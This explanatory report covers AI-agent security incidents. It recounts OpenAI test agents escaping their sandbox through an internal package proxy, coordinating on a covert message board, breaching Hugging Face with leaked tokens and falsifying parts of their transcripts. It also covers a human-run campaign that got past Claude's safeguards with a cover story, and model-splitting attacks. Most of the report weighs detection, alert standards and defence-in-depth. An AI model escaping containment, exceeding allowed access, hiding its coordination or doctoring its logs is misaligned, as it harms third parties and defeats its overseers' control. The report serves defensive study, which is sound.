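### How OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face

The Decoder reports that METR, which evaluates AI systems, has recorded 44 cases in which agents from leading developers acted against their users' wishes, escaped from a test environment or fabricated results. The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face is unusually useful for studying outgoing traffic because the developer, the victim and outside investigators all published accounts.

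OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could exploit security flaws. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and on a more persistent research model that OpenAI never intended to release. OpenAI had turned off some safeguards so the results would reflect the models' full abilities. The agents had no direct internet access, but they could request software packages from Artifactory.

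Agents had been misusing Artifactory since the spring. On 12 May, during a training run, an agent that needed a missing file left a note there asking other agents to upload it. Other agents found such notes and added their own, using the service as a message board. On 26 May, agents exploited a flaw that made Artifactory fetch pages from the internet for them. The same day, agents in an unrelated project used WebCache to write to Hugging Face, using access tokens that Hugging Face users had accidentally published, and set up a relay there for further requests.

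In late June, agents took administrator control of Artifactory and used it so heavily that it failed on 4 July. OpenAI rebuilt the service, blocked the flaws it had found and resumed the tests on 7 July. Less than two days after the rebuilt service came online, agents had used it to reach the internet again. When one agent tried to connect directly on 9 July, OpenAI's network controls stopped it, so it went through Artifactory instead.

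In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) estimate that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the main message board between 8 and 13 July, and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. The investigators, from the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research, conclude that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the test was scored. OpenAI puts more emphasis on the agents' search for the answers.

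The agents first took over a customer's testing application on Modal, an outside cloud service, and used it as a base. From there, they exploited the way Hugging Face processes datasets to run commands on its servers, then collected credentials and moved into several internal systems. According to the Hugging Face account quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), they reached five customer datasets, whose names suggested a connection to the tests.

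### When each act came to light

The table combines the companies' accounts. Times are in UTC.

| Act | When it occurred | When someone noticed | Who noticed | Signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents reach the internet through Artifactory | 26 May | Around 26 May | An internal OpenAI team | Forbidden internet access and use of the message board; how the team saw them is not stated |
| Agents set up a relay on Hugging Face through WebCache | 26 May | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
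| Agents scan OpenAI's research network | Not stated | 27 June | OpenAI's security monitoring | A sweep of network ports |
| Agents take administrator control of Artifactory | 26 June | 5 July | OpenAI's incident responders | An alert after the service failed |
| Agents reach the internet through the rebuilt Artifactory | 8 July, 00:06 | Not stated | OpenAI | Investigation after the incident |
| Agents take over the application hosted on Modal | 9 July | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
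| Agents enter Hugging Face's production systems | 11 July, 04:38 | By 13 July | Hugging Face | Several security signals that together looked suspicious |
| Agents break out into OpenAI's own cloud systems | 19 July | 19 July, 12:03 | OpenAI's security monitoring | Unusual identity-related API calls |
| OpenAI links its agents to the Hugging Face intrusion | – | 20 July | OpenAI and Hugging Face | Matching credentials and other traces |

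Hugging Face does not give the exact time of detection, but Dubach reports in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that the company cut off the agents' access on 13 July, at most about two and a half days after the first recorded entry into its production systems. OpenAI's decisive alert came eleven and a half days after agents regained internet access, and three days after Hugging Face publicly announced the intrusion.

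None of OpenAI's three alerts came from traffic to Hugging Face. The first came from a scan, the second from a broken service and the third from actions against OpenAI's own systems that played no part in the intrusion. OpenAI made the connection to Hugging Face only when its investigators found the company's credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside service. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials while responding to its own incident, and had found the address of OpenAI's Artifactory server in its records.

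Hugging Face had to recognise the attack from many weak signals. skybrian's *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face* reposts extracts from the company's reconstruction of about 17,600 actions. The few that succeeded were hidden among thousands of failures across several systems. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits a system that uses a language model to sort security alerts, and says the combination of alerts exposed the intrusion.

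The agents also left signs that a careful human attacker probably would not have left. According to Elastic, they repeated actions that had already succeeded, followed skilled steps with malformed commands, and used search terms that revealed their interest in the test. Elastic suggests using such signs to interpret other alerts but not to block traffic. An alarm designed for destructive behaviour might have missed the agents because, according to a Hugging Face employee cited in Fortune (2026), they were exploring what they could do and were fairly cautious.

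### What better filtering and logging would have changed

OpenAI restricted where agents could connect directly, and that control worked when an agent tested it on 9 July. However, agents could still connect indirectly through Artifactory. A separate firewall limiting Artifactory's own connections to a few package collections would have blocked the agents' first known visit after the rebuild, to a public bug-tracking page. The firewall would have had to be outside Artifactory, because agents later gained control of the service and could have changed any limit within it.

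Jason Keirstead, of the AI security company LangGuard AI, told The Stack that giving the test agents access to a caching proxy such as Artifactory was "entirely unnecessary". OpenAI provided it because some work required packages, and an internal service seemed safer than letting agents download them from the internet. Testers can often install packages before a test begins, though this is harder when they don't know which ones an agent will need. After the incident, OpenAI removed Artifactory from this research environment.

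A rule against uploads would probably have stopped the activity through WebCache on 26 May. Agents looking for a missing file had a plausible reason to read pages on Hugging Face, but no reason to create a repository or set up a relay there.

Better attribution would also have helped investigators. Many of OpenAI's research tasks shared one Artifactory credential, so investigators could not tell from the credential alone which agent had made a request. A separate credential for each task, as in the hospital example, would have let the service link each note to an agent and let investigators find the other agents it was communicating with. OpenAI removed the shared credential from new tasks in early July but did not recognise how important the message board was.

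The later message board carried messages in folder names. Wijk and colleagues counted 70,000 messages and files in about five days, or roughly 14,000 a day. Agents that only install packages should rarely need to create folders, so comparing folder creation with a normal baseline might have exposed the board within hours. Neither company has tested this idea against the logs, and a busy package service may produce more harmless folder creation than expected.

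Better detection alone would not have been enough. After the alert on 27 June, OpenAI's responders correctly traced the scan to an ExploitGym test and found that agents were using Artifactory to exchange messages and reach other parts of the network. But the on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. Two weeks later, agents entered Hugging Face's production systems. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as one of several warnings that OpenAI missed or did not act on, and OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have led to an earlier response.

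Logs of an agent's tool calls may also be unreliable if the agent can influence them. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts examined, making it appear that they had run a different command. All cases were small in scale. OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately see. The two accounts may refer to different records, since the investigators worked from transcripts and did not check OpenAI's monitoring. A gateway's record provides an independent check because it shows the connection even if the agent disguised the command that opened it.

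The three investigators spent only six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable, to read more than a thousand very long transcripts. They also lacked a complete record of the relevant activity, so the numbers of agents and messages are best treated as estimates.

### What the companies have changed

On 20 July, OpenAI cut most of the traffic leaving the affected environment and at first denied its tasks all outgoing network access. By 26 August it was introducing a more permanent design in which high-risk tasks are not allowed to reach the internet directly or through another service, although some can use saved web content. Separate gateways and firewalls enforce the limits, with controls to prevent a compromised service from changing them. OpenAI is also adding checks for unusual traffic volumes and stolen data on the connections it still permits,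 along with decoys of the kind that might have given an early warning.

OpenAI also now has monitors that read a model's tool calls and its chain of thought, the text in which it reasons before acting. The company aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. For the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity if they cannot rule out a false alarm within another 30 minutes. Under this rule, staff might have stopped the test after the scan on 27 June, provided that OpenAI had classed the scan as severe.

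OpenAI claims that its current monitoring of the agents' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before they breached Hugging Face. This is plausible, because the agents often wrote openly about what they were doing. But OpenAI made this assessment itself, already knowing what to look for, and has not said how many false alarms the same monitors raise in ordinary research. If false alarms wake staff several times a night, they may soon give the alerts less attention.

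The incident is also weak evidence of how often customers' agents would behave this way, because the tests lacked two safeguards. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that the first, its normal coding software and instructions, reduced the models' tendency to attack systems outside the test to less than 1% of the earlier level. The second, a separate model that reviews risky tool calls, would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run that OpenAI checked.

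Hugging Face has closed the routes that the agents used, replaced the affected credentials and tightened its rules on what can run in its clusters. A serious alert now reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week. The intrusion happened mostly over a weekend, which suggests that response times had been a problem, though the company has not published how long its staff took to react.

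Hugging Face also recommends that organisations keep a capable model ready to run on their own computers. When its staff tried to analyse the attack with commercial models, the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. The staff switched to GLM-5.2, a freely downloadable model, and finished the analysis in hours instead of the usual days. Running the model locally also kept the stolen credentials in the logs from leaving the company's network.

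The Decoder reports that METR wants AI companies to track such incidents systematically and to have independent researchers lead or review investigations of the worst ones. Independent researchers have not yet checked OpenAI's account of its own alerts and response in this incident, because both were outside the scope of the investigation by Wijk and colleagues.

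## Sharing alerts when one campaign is spread over many services

Hugging Face shut OpenAI's agents out of its systems on 13 July, but the two companies took another week to discover that their evidence matched. Matching evidence is harder when an unknown attacker targets dozens of organisations at once, as in the espionage campaign of September 2025 that Anthropic named GTG-1002. Anthropic, as the model provider, could see most of that campaign by itself.

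### What Anthropic saw that the targets did not

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) reports that the group's human operators chose about 30 targets, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. They told Claude that they worked for security firms and were testing defences. Their attack program, which they had built around Claude Code, divided each intrusion into small jobs that looked legitimate individually, such as scanning a network or testing a password, and gave these to several instances of Claude.

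A targeted bank could see the scans and, if the attack got further, logins with genuine but stolen passwords. It could not tell that a chemical company was being attacked in the same way. Anthropic could see the cover story, the targets, and Claude's progress notes on each one, as well as requests arriving at several per second, much faster than a person could type them. After noticing the activity, Anthropic spent ten days tracing its extent, banning accounts and notifying affected organisations as it went.

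Anthropic also saw only part of the campaign. The framework kept track of the overall attack outside Claude, and the cover story worked until the sustained activity triggered detection. The group also appears to have passed its access to other teams, whose later work Anthropic may not have seen. Claude sometimes claimed to have passwords that did not work, so its records did not reliably show which intrusions had succeeded. Anthropic confirmed only a handful. A victim's login records could help identify the others, which is a good reason for AI providers and victims to share evidence with each other.

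### The dispute over "80 to 90%"

Anthropic estimated that AI carried out 80 to 90% of the campaign's tactical work. It inferred this from the speed, volume and pattern of requests but did not define the unit of work, which greatly affects the result. In one of its examples, Claude spent two to six hours extracting and sorting a database, and a person spent 5 to 20 minutes reviewing the results. People accounted for roughly 5% of the time in that example but a much larger share of the campaign's important decisions, because they chose the targets, approved the move from scanning to breaking in, and decided which data to take. In a shorter summary, Anthropic estimated that people made perhaps four to six critical decisions per campaign.

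None of these measures clearly includes the work of building the framework. Lawfare reports that Jacob Klein, the head of Anthropic's threat intelligence team, called this work the hardest and most "human intensive" part of the system. He also thought one person using the finished framework could do the work of about ten.

Outside researchers were divided. SecureWorld's *Anthropic* quotes Michal Wozniak, an independent researcher, who called the campaign "fancy automation, nothing else". According to a BleepingComputer article in the AI Incident Database, much of the scepticism arose because Anthropic published no indicators. The company also did not answer the outlet's technical questions. Without indicators, other organisations could not search their own logs for the same attacker.

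The two sides disagree less than the headlines suggested. Anthropic told reporters that effective attacks of this kind still need skilled people, according to CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*. The percentage of the work done by AI remains unverified, but the case for monitoring at the provider does not depend on it, because Anthropic would have had the same view of 30 targets if the true share had been 50%.

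### When attackers divide the work among models

A provider's advantage shrinks if an attacker uses several models. Jones and colleagues tested this in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (2024). They split a harmful task, sending the difficult but harmless-looking parts to a capable model and the easy but harmful parts to a weaker model that refuses less often.

Mittelsteadt and colleagues report that combining Claude 3 Opus with Llama 70B raised the success rate at generating malicious code to 43%, compared with 3% when the models were used separately. Those models are several generations old, so the percentages are weak evidence about current models. But the capable model's provider still faces the same difficulty, because it receives only the requests that look harmless.

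Attackers have since combined models in real campaigns. One attacker used Claude Code and GPT-4.1 against the Mexican government. Another used DeepSeek, an openly released model, for reconnaissance and Claude to assess vulnerabilities and run attack tools. Unit 42, the research team of Palo Alto Networks, describes a Chinese-speaking attacker who directed a DeepSeek agent through the messaging app Telegram and had also configured Qwen and other models. The agent found targets and started attacks on its own, but the confirmed damage came from the attacker's manual work. It is unclear from these cases how much combining models helps attackers.

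Stolen API keys can spread the evidence of one campaign across several customers' accounts, even within one provider. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers operations from December 2025 to August 2026, describes a lone activist who attacked European political organisations for a month using only other customers' keys. The activity was mixed with each key owner's legitimate traffic. Another attacker stole an AI company's keys for several providers, so no single provider would have received all the attacker's requests.

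If an attacker runs an openly released model on machines they control, no model provider is monitoring it. Such models are no longer much weaker than closed ones. Mittelsteadt and colleagues note that in April 2026 the open model GLM-5.1 scored higher than Claude 4.6 on CyberGym, a test of vulnerability analysis. If the attacker rents the machines, the cloud company may notice unusual computing activity. Otherwise, the evidence is scattered among the targets and the services the attack passes through.

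Organisations can sometimes connect the parts of a campaign, though both of the following cases depended on someone choosing to publish or get in touch. In July 2026, Microsoft described a method of stealing data and delivering malware through hotel Wi-Fi. Anthropic later identified the same method in the work of a Russian espionage group it had observed using Claude. Separately, a tip from outside investigators led Anthropic to an account producing Russian propaganda in the Central African Republic.

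### A standard form for alerts

Mittelsteadt and colleagues propose a standard for public security alerts about agents. Model providers and other companies that supply agents' infrastructure would issue most of these alerts. Public alerts can reach a small hospital that has neither the staff nor the money to join a sharing organisation, but today's alerts vary so much that they are hard to use. The table compares the main fields in the proposal with what Anthropic published about GTG-1002 in November 2025.

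| Field | What the alert would contain | What Anthropic published |
|---|---|---|
| Model and version | The exact model and checkpoint (saved version) | "Claude Code", with no model version |
| Set-up | The framework, how the attacker got round safeguards, and any groups of agents or hijacked agents | The framework in outline, and the cover story |
| Degree of automation | An estimate that uses an agreed definition | 80–90%, undefined |
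| Tools used | The tools and the pattern in which the agent used them | General types of open-source tool |
| Methods | Techniques described in a common vocabulary | An account of each phase, without standard codes |
| Addresses, domains and file hashes | Included, but with low priority | None |
| Timing | Publication within an agreed period | About two months after detection |
| Form | Text for people and a version for software | A PDF for people |

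An alert would also include the basics NIST recommends for any threat bulletin, such as the affected platforms, severity and available remedies.

Knowing the model version would let researchers collect samples from the same model and look for recognisable habits. The description of the framework matters at least as much, because Lugoloobi and colleagues found that those habits often do not carry over to another framework. An agreed definition of automation would let governments compare incidents. The definition might be based on how many actions an agent takes between human approvals, for example, and it would have to specify whether building the framework counts as human work.

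Timing is harder to standardise. People who discover a software flaw usually give its maker time to fix it before they publish, and Mittelsteadt and colleagues suggest adapting that practice. But alerts about an attack in progress cannot wait as long, because an attacker banned by one provider can move to another that has not been warned.

Sharing practices have improved in some respects. Anthropic's September 2026 report lists indicators for several cases, including attackers' IP addresses and domains, but some of the operations it covers date from as long as nine months earlier. Anthropic says it shared intelligence with authorities and industry partners before publication where appropriate. Mittelsteadt and colleagues object to this kind of selective sharing because organisations outside the chosen group may get no timely warning.

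They want an industry group to write the first version quickly and revise it often. They prefer the Agentic AI Foundation, which looks after MCP and has many member organisations. A body more widely trusted internationally, such as NIST or the incident responders' association FIRST, could take over later.

### Why methods rank above IP addresses

The proposal ranks indicators using the "Pyramid of Pain", a well-known scheme that orders them by how hard they are for an attacker to change. File hashes and IP addresses are near the bottom, followed by domain names and other traces that an attack leaves on a computer or network. Tools are near the top, and the attacker's methods are at the top.

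A file's hash changes if the attacker alters a single byte. Google documented malware called PROMPTFLUX, which contains an instruction for the Gemini model to rewrite its code every hour. If that worked as intended, a hash shared a day later would be 24 versions out of date. The Russian group in Anthropic's 2026 report used agents to test its malware against security products and rebuild it until the products no longer recognised it. Many attacks also leave no malicious file to hash. The security company CrowdStrike found that 79% of the attacks it detected in 2025 used no malware.

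An IP address is almost as easy to replace, and the next customer to rent it may be innocent. Old addresses still have some use, because a hospital can search last month's logs for an address that an attacker has already abandoned.

Some methods are much harder to change because the attack cannot succeed without them. An attacker who wants to copy a database has to read it, whatever address or program they use. But honest users read databases too, so even a durable indicator may not distinguish attackers from them.

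In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) matched the behaviour of 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attack techniques. About 65% of the accounts had used Claude to disguise files or code, so an alert that listed only this technique would fit most of them.

GTG-1002 had the highest possible score on Anthropic's measure of risk, but its list of techniques looked ordinary. It used 30, and although the median was 16, several low-risk accounts used more. The group stood out because its agent chained techniques together and chose the next step without waiting for a person. ATT&CK has no codes for that behaviour yet. Guru and colleagues say that Anthropic is discussing how to add it with MITRE, which maintains ATT&CK.

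Indicators of behaviour could help fill this gap. They describe a chain of actions instead of a single technique, like the suspicious sequences a service can look for in its request logs. Mittelsteadt and colleagues want the standard to include them, but acknowledge that researchers are still working out how to define and classify them.

Tools rank high because only a limited number suit a given job, and an agent inside a victim's network may have to use whatever is already there. But GTG-1002 relied mostly on standard open-source security tools, and at least two of the attackers in Anthropic's 2026 report used publicly available attack frameworks. A description of such a framework's traffic could help a company recognise many different attackers. Because it would also match professional testers using the same software, a shared match would be weak evidence that two incidents came from one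 group.

### Fitting the alert into STIX

Mittelsteadt and colleagues call for alerts that software can read, but do not choose a format. An obvious candidate is STIX (Structured Threat Information Expression), an existing standard that many security products can import. This shortened, invented example describes one IP address:

```
{
  "type": "indicator",
  "name": "Server used to test stolen passwords",
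  "pattern": "[ipv4-addr:value = '203.0.113.7']",
  "pattern_type": "stix",
  "valid_from": "2026-10-01T12:00:00Z",
  "valid_until": "2026-10-03T12:00:00Z",
  "confidence": 70
}
```

A company's software could check its connection records for the pattern and stop using the pattern after two days. STIX also has objects for campaigns, tools and attack techniques, and relationships that link them. An alert could therefore record that a campaign uses a certain tool and give the ATT&CK code for each technique. A companion protocol, TAXII, delivers the objects to subscribers.

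STIX 2.1, the current version, has no standard field for a model's version or an attack's degree of automation. Publishers can add such fields through extensions, but recipients' software will use them only if its developers have agreed on the same ones. The main technical job of an alert standard would be to define these shared fields.

STIX is less suited to sequences of events. A STIX pattern can specify that one event followed another within five minutes, but it works best for events that STIX already defines, such as network connections and changes to files. A rule about exporting a customer list and then creating a public link would need either an extension or a different rule language, and a STIX indicator can contain the latter. Each company would also have to adapt the rule to use its own API's function names.

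### The proposed Agentic Cybersecurity Exchange

A public alert describes a campaign that somebody has already recognised. Mittelsteadt and colleagues also propose an Agentic Cybersecurity Exchange (ACE) to find campaigns that no single company can recognise alone. Model providers and cloud companies would send the exchange signals of suspicious activity. It would look for connections between those signals, warn affected organisations, and help members coordinate their response.

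To see what combining signals can achieve, suppose two model providers have the same million customers, 20 of whom are splitting attacks between them. Each provider's detector flags half of the harmful customers and 0.1% of the harmless ones.

| Customers flagged by | Harmful | Harmless | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| One provider | 10 | About 1,000 | 1% |
| Both, if their mistakes are independent | 5 | About 1 | 83% |
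| Both, if 5% of one provider's false alarms recur at the other | 5 | About 50 | 9% |

The last row is probably more realistic, since both providers may flag a professional security tester. Requiring both flags misses 15 of the 20 attackers, so the providers would still need their own investigations. The example also assumes that the providers can tell when two accounts belong to the same customer, which is difficult if the attacker uses false names or stolen keys. Agent identifiers would help with agents that carry them, but Mittelsteadt and colleagues describe matching agents without them as an open research problem.

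The exchange would also need data quickly. One possible model is CRISP, a programme in which electricity companies install devices that automatically send network data to a central team for analysis. It covers about 70% of the North American electricity market. An ACE version might place sensors where members' APIs receive requests, or collect data from a shared network of decoys. Mittelsteadt and colleagues recommend a small pilot to identify technical, regulatory and competitive obstacles before any wider use.

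### How it would differ from existing bodies

The main inspiration for ACE is the Global Signal Exchange, which Google launched in 2024 to share information about fraud and scams. It has grown from 40 million signals to more than 700 million, and about 60% of the signals were new to the organisations that received them. Google, Meta, Amazon and Microsoft all take part, so large competitors can evidently share data on a common threat. The figures don't measure how many signals were accurate or how much fraud they prevented. A scam website's address is also much easier to share than a conversation in which someone may be planning an attack.

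Most existing bodies serve one industry or country. An Information Sharing and Analysis Center (ISAC) helps companies in a sector, such as banking or energy, protect themselves from all kinds of threats. Some ISACs are international, and the financial one has members in more than 70 countries. But a single campaign can span several sectors, as GTG-1002 did when it targeted financial institutions, chemical companies and governments. ACE would bring together the companies whose services attackers use and aim to protect the public as well as its members.

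The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, already shares security information. But its rules exclude cloud companies that do not develop frontier models, its few members are all American, and it also works on biosecurity and wider AI policy. Mittelsteadt and colleagues conclude that a new body with a single purpose would do better. Expanding the Forum might be quicker, though, because its members already have some experience sharing information with one another.

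ACE, which Mittelsteadt and colleagues proposed in May 2026, does not appear to have been set up. The closest development to it is the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), which the Linux Foundation opened for public comment on 4 August. An alliance of more than 120 technology organisations proposed SAFE, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*. The draft guidelines cover collecting incidents and near misses confidentially and notifying those affected, according to *Linux Foundation seeks AI security incident sharing rules* (Tarre, 2026).

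SAFE is so far a set of draft guidelines. It focuses on learning from incidents after they happen, including failures that involve no attacker, whereas ACE would also try to connect signals during an attack. NVIDIA's *AI Leaders Propose SAFE Guidelines for Cybersecurity Transparency* names NVIDIA, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face and Red Hat among SAFE's drafters. That list is incomplete, but it doesn't include Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, which would be able to see misuse of their own models, as Anthropic did with GTG-1002.

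### Why companies might not report

A company that reports an attack pays for the investigation and risks embarrassment, while most of the benefit goes to others, including its competitors. It may also fear breaking privacy or competition law. In the United States, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies that share information about cyber threats, but its future is uncertain.

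Mittelsteadt and colleagues answer that CRISP's success suggests companies can overcome the privacy, legal and competitive obstacles. They cite the Global Signal Exchange as evidence that large technology companies are willing to build such a body. They propose government funding and clearer legal protection for companies that share in good faith. These measures would make reporting less expensive and less legally risky, but membership would still be voluntary, and a provider that chose not to look for misuse would have nothing to report.

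Companies may publish striking stories more readily than lists of indicators, because a dramatic report can advertise both a model's abilities and its maker's vigilance. One critic dismissed Anthropic's account of GTG-1002 as "marketing guff". A standard with required fields would make it easier to notice what a company had left out.

### Confidential data and false accusations

A model provider's evidence may include customers' conversations, source code or medical details. Storing this material centrally would create a serious privacy risk and attract thieves. The exchange would often need only a small part of it, such as a server's address or a description of a sequence of tool calls.

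Even an IP address can be sensitive, and hashing it gives little protection. The older but still common IPv4 system has only about 4.3 billion addresses, so anyone with an ordinary computer can hash them all and look for a match. Secure multi-party computation offers better protection because it lets two companies find the entries their lists share without revealing the others. It works well for exact matches, such as addresses or account numbers, but is much harder to use for comparing the meaning of two conversations. Mittelsteadt and colleagues recommend research into the minimum data needed for detection.

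Sharing alerts can also spread mistakes. If an attacker uses a stolen key, the activity appears to come from the key's owner, and an alert that names the account could lead several providers to ban the victim. False evidence that attackers plant in decoys can also mislead recipients.

An alert can reduce this danger by distinguishing a compromised account from a malicious one and by including the evidence, a confidence level and an expiry date. STIX also lets a publisher revoke an indicator, although a customer who has already lost access would need a way to appeal. Recipients can treat a shared alert as a reason to check their own records, and block automatically only when those records support it. This is slower, but it makes one company's mistake less likely to cut a customer off everywhere.

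### Attackers who read the alerts

Attackers can learn from public alerts what defenders have noticed. An agent could read a new alert and replace the listed addresses, files or tools within minutes, before many organisations have acted on it.

Releasing details in stages would help. A provider could first warn the victims and the companies able to stop the attack, then publish the rest soon afterwards. Alerts that emphasise methods stay useful longer than lists of addresses, although a description detailed enough to detect a method may help other attackers copy it. Mittelsteadt and colleagues want the standard's deadlines to account for attackers who read alerts, but do not say how long a delay should last.

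Delaying an alert hides less from attackers than it might seem to, because they can discover on their own that they have been detected. The Russian group tested security products and learned that they detected its malware, without waiting for anyone to publish. An attacker whose accounts have just been banned also knows that the provider has noticed. A long delay mainly leaves the other targets uninformed.

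## How detection holds up against agents that adapt and act in parallel

Attackers learn from the defences they meet as well as from published alerts. If a shop's API refuses an agent's request for another customer's order, the agent can infer that this function checks ownership and look for one that does not. A conventional bot repeats its routine, so a defence that stops it once will usually stop every copy of it. An adaptive agent may fail many times before it succeeds, so stopping it depends largely on whether the defender notices the failures and removes the agent before then.

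### Lohn's model of layered defences

In *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (2025), Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) models attacks on an organisation with several layers of defence, such as passwords, firewalls and restricted permissions.

In the simplest case, which Lohn calls a blockade, nobody looks for the attacker. Each of n layers of defense fails independently with probability p, so an attacker gets through all of them with probability pⁿ. With N attackers, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − pⁿ)ᴺ. If five attackers face ten layers that each fail 43% of the time, the chance of a breach is about 1 in 1,000. Each added layer multiplies an attacker's chance by 0.43, so about 16 more layers would offset a millionfold increase in attackers.

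In a delay strategy, the layers only have to slow the attacker while defenders search for it. If defenders discover attackers at rate λ and each layer takes time τ to overcome, an attack gets through n layers undiscovered with probability e^(−λτn). When both sides double their speed, this probability stays the same, although the attacker can fit more attacks into a month. When only the attacker speeds up, the probability rises sharply. With 20 layers and λτ equal to 1, an attack has about a two in a billion chance of getting through undiscovered. If the attacker works twice as fast, that chance rises to about 45 in a million, and the defender needs 40 layers to bring it back to the earlier level.

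In Lohn's last case, which is the closest to an adaptive agent, an attacker that has broken a layer can always pass it again. The defenders detect each failed attempt with probability d, and when they do, they expel the attacker and repair everything it broke. If each attempt on an unbroken layer succeeds with probability p, the attacker fails n(1 − p)/p times on average before it has broken all n layers, so Lohn estimates its chance of remaining undetected as (1 − d) to that power.

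In his example, 100,000 attackers face 15 layers of defense. Each layer takes an average of 20 attempts to break, and defenders detect 5% of failed attempts. By his formula, the chance that even one attacker gets through all 15 layers is under 5%. Doubling the number of layers, the attempts per layer or the detection rate would reduce that chance to about one in 100 million.

Lohn concludes that small improvements in defence can offset exponential increases in the number of attackers. Mittelsteadt and colleagues rely on this result when they argue that governments and companies should prioritise detection.

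### An illustration with five layers

The following figures are invented, but they show why weak detection can still be useful. An agent attempts a layer and passes with probability p. If it fails, the defender detects and expels it with probability d. Otherwise, the agent tries again. Its chance of passing the layer undetected is the sum of its chances of doing so on the first attempt, the second and so on:

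```
p + (1 - p)(1 - d)p + [(1 - p)(1 - d)]²p + ... = p / (p + (1 - p)d)
```

The table uses p = 0.1 and five identical layers.

| Share of failures detected (d) | Chance of passing one layer | Chance of passing all five | Chance that at least one of 500 campaigns passes all five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.05 | 69% | 16% | Almost 100% |
| 0.2 | 36% | 0.6% | 95% |

Without detection, the agent always eventually succeeds, because it can keep trying. Detecting one failure in 20 reduces its chance of success to 16%, and detecting one in five reduces it to 0.6%. A detector that misses most failures can therefore stop most campaigns, because a persistent agent fails many times.

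The same formula shows that Lohn's example underestimates the attackers' chances. He uses the average number of failures, but attackers who remain undetected tend, by luck, to have failed less often than average. When the calculation includes every possible number of failures, an attacker in his example has a 51% chance of passing each layer. On average, four or five of the 100,000 attackers would pass all 15 layers, and the chance of at least one breach is about 99%.

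His broader conclusion still holds after the correction. The defender needs 22 layers instead of 15 to bring the chance of a breach below 5%. Keeping 15 layers but doubling the detection rate to 10% reduces the chance to about 1%.

Neither calculation accounts for false alarms. A service that makes its detectors more sensitive will usually flag more honest customers too. Lohn suggests that AI could make these extra alerts easier to review, but the evidence for AI-assisted triage does not yet show how many real attacks it would dismiss.

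### Hundreds of campaigns at once

If detection has a 0.6% chance of failing against each campaign, an attacker who runs 500 independent campaigns will succeed about three times on average and has about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

The effect on each organisation depends on how the attacker spreads the campaigns. A company facing all 500 will probably suffer a breach, and its staff will also have to detect and expel the other 497 or so. If each campaign targets a different hospital, each hospital has a 99.4% chance of keeping its attacker out, but the health sector can expect about three breaches.

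Lohn's model predicts that increasing the number of defensive layers from five to nine would reduce the chance of a breach from 95% to under 5%. The defender would need 16 layers to keep the chance that low against 500,000 campaigns.

Attackers already run many campaigns in parallel. The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks* reports that CrowdStrike attributed breaches of about 140 targets in 11 days to a Chinese group using agents built on the ARTEX attack framework. The FBI warned in November 2026 that ARTEX lets people with little technical skill run complex operations against several targets at once.

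Small organisations may notice the change most. In Help Net Security's *ARTEX, Cairn and friends* (2026), Florian Roth of the security company Nextron Systems explains that skilled attackers used to be scarce and concentrated on valuable targets, while everyone else mostly faced automated scans. An attacker can now use an agent to study a small company's old APIs and forgotten web addresses, so obscurity protects it less.

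### When the assumptions fail

Lohn has also warned that layered defence was breaking down against adaptive attackers operating at scale, in an article that CSET summarised in *Anthropic's AI Attack Threatens the Strategy at the Foundation of Cybersecurity* (2025). But Lohn (2026) kept the same equations in a new version of his paper and still concluded that layered defences have some chance of holding.

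The illustration assumes that every campaign starts from scratch, that the detectors at different layers make errors independently, and that detection leads immediately to expulsion. Its results may not hold for real defences that don't meet these assumptions. The next table shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time, with d at 0.2 and five layers.

| Change to the illustration | Chance that one campaign succeeds | Campaigns needed for a 95% chance of a breach |
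|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6% | About 510 |
| Campaigns already know how to pass three of the layers | 13% | 22 |
| 5% of campaigns use a method that every detector misses | 5.6% | 53 |
| Defenders act in time on only a quarter of detections | 16% | 18 |

Lohn assumes attackers will avoid sharing lessons widely in case defenders are listening. That assumption is reasonable for rival criminal groups, but agents working for one operator can privately pool what they learn. The agents that attacked Hugging Face exchanged tens of thousands of messages and files.

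Defenders can share lessons too. If the shop fixes a faulty ownership check after one campaign, the repair stops every other campaign that relied on the fault. Lohn's calculation omits this benefit, which makes the model more pessimistic in that respect. In practice, the outcome depends on whether attackers can use a lesson before defenders repair the layer.

Adding layers helps less when detectors share blind spots. If 5% of campaigns use a method that every detector misses, doubling the layers from five to ten still leaves a 5% chance that a campaign succeeds. Detectors can share a blind spot when they all read a log that the agent has altered, or when one language model reviews all their alerts and the same misleading text makes it misjudge each one.

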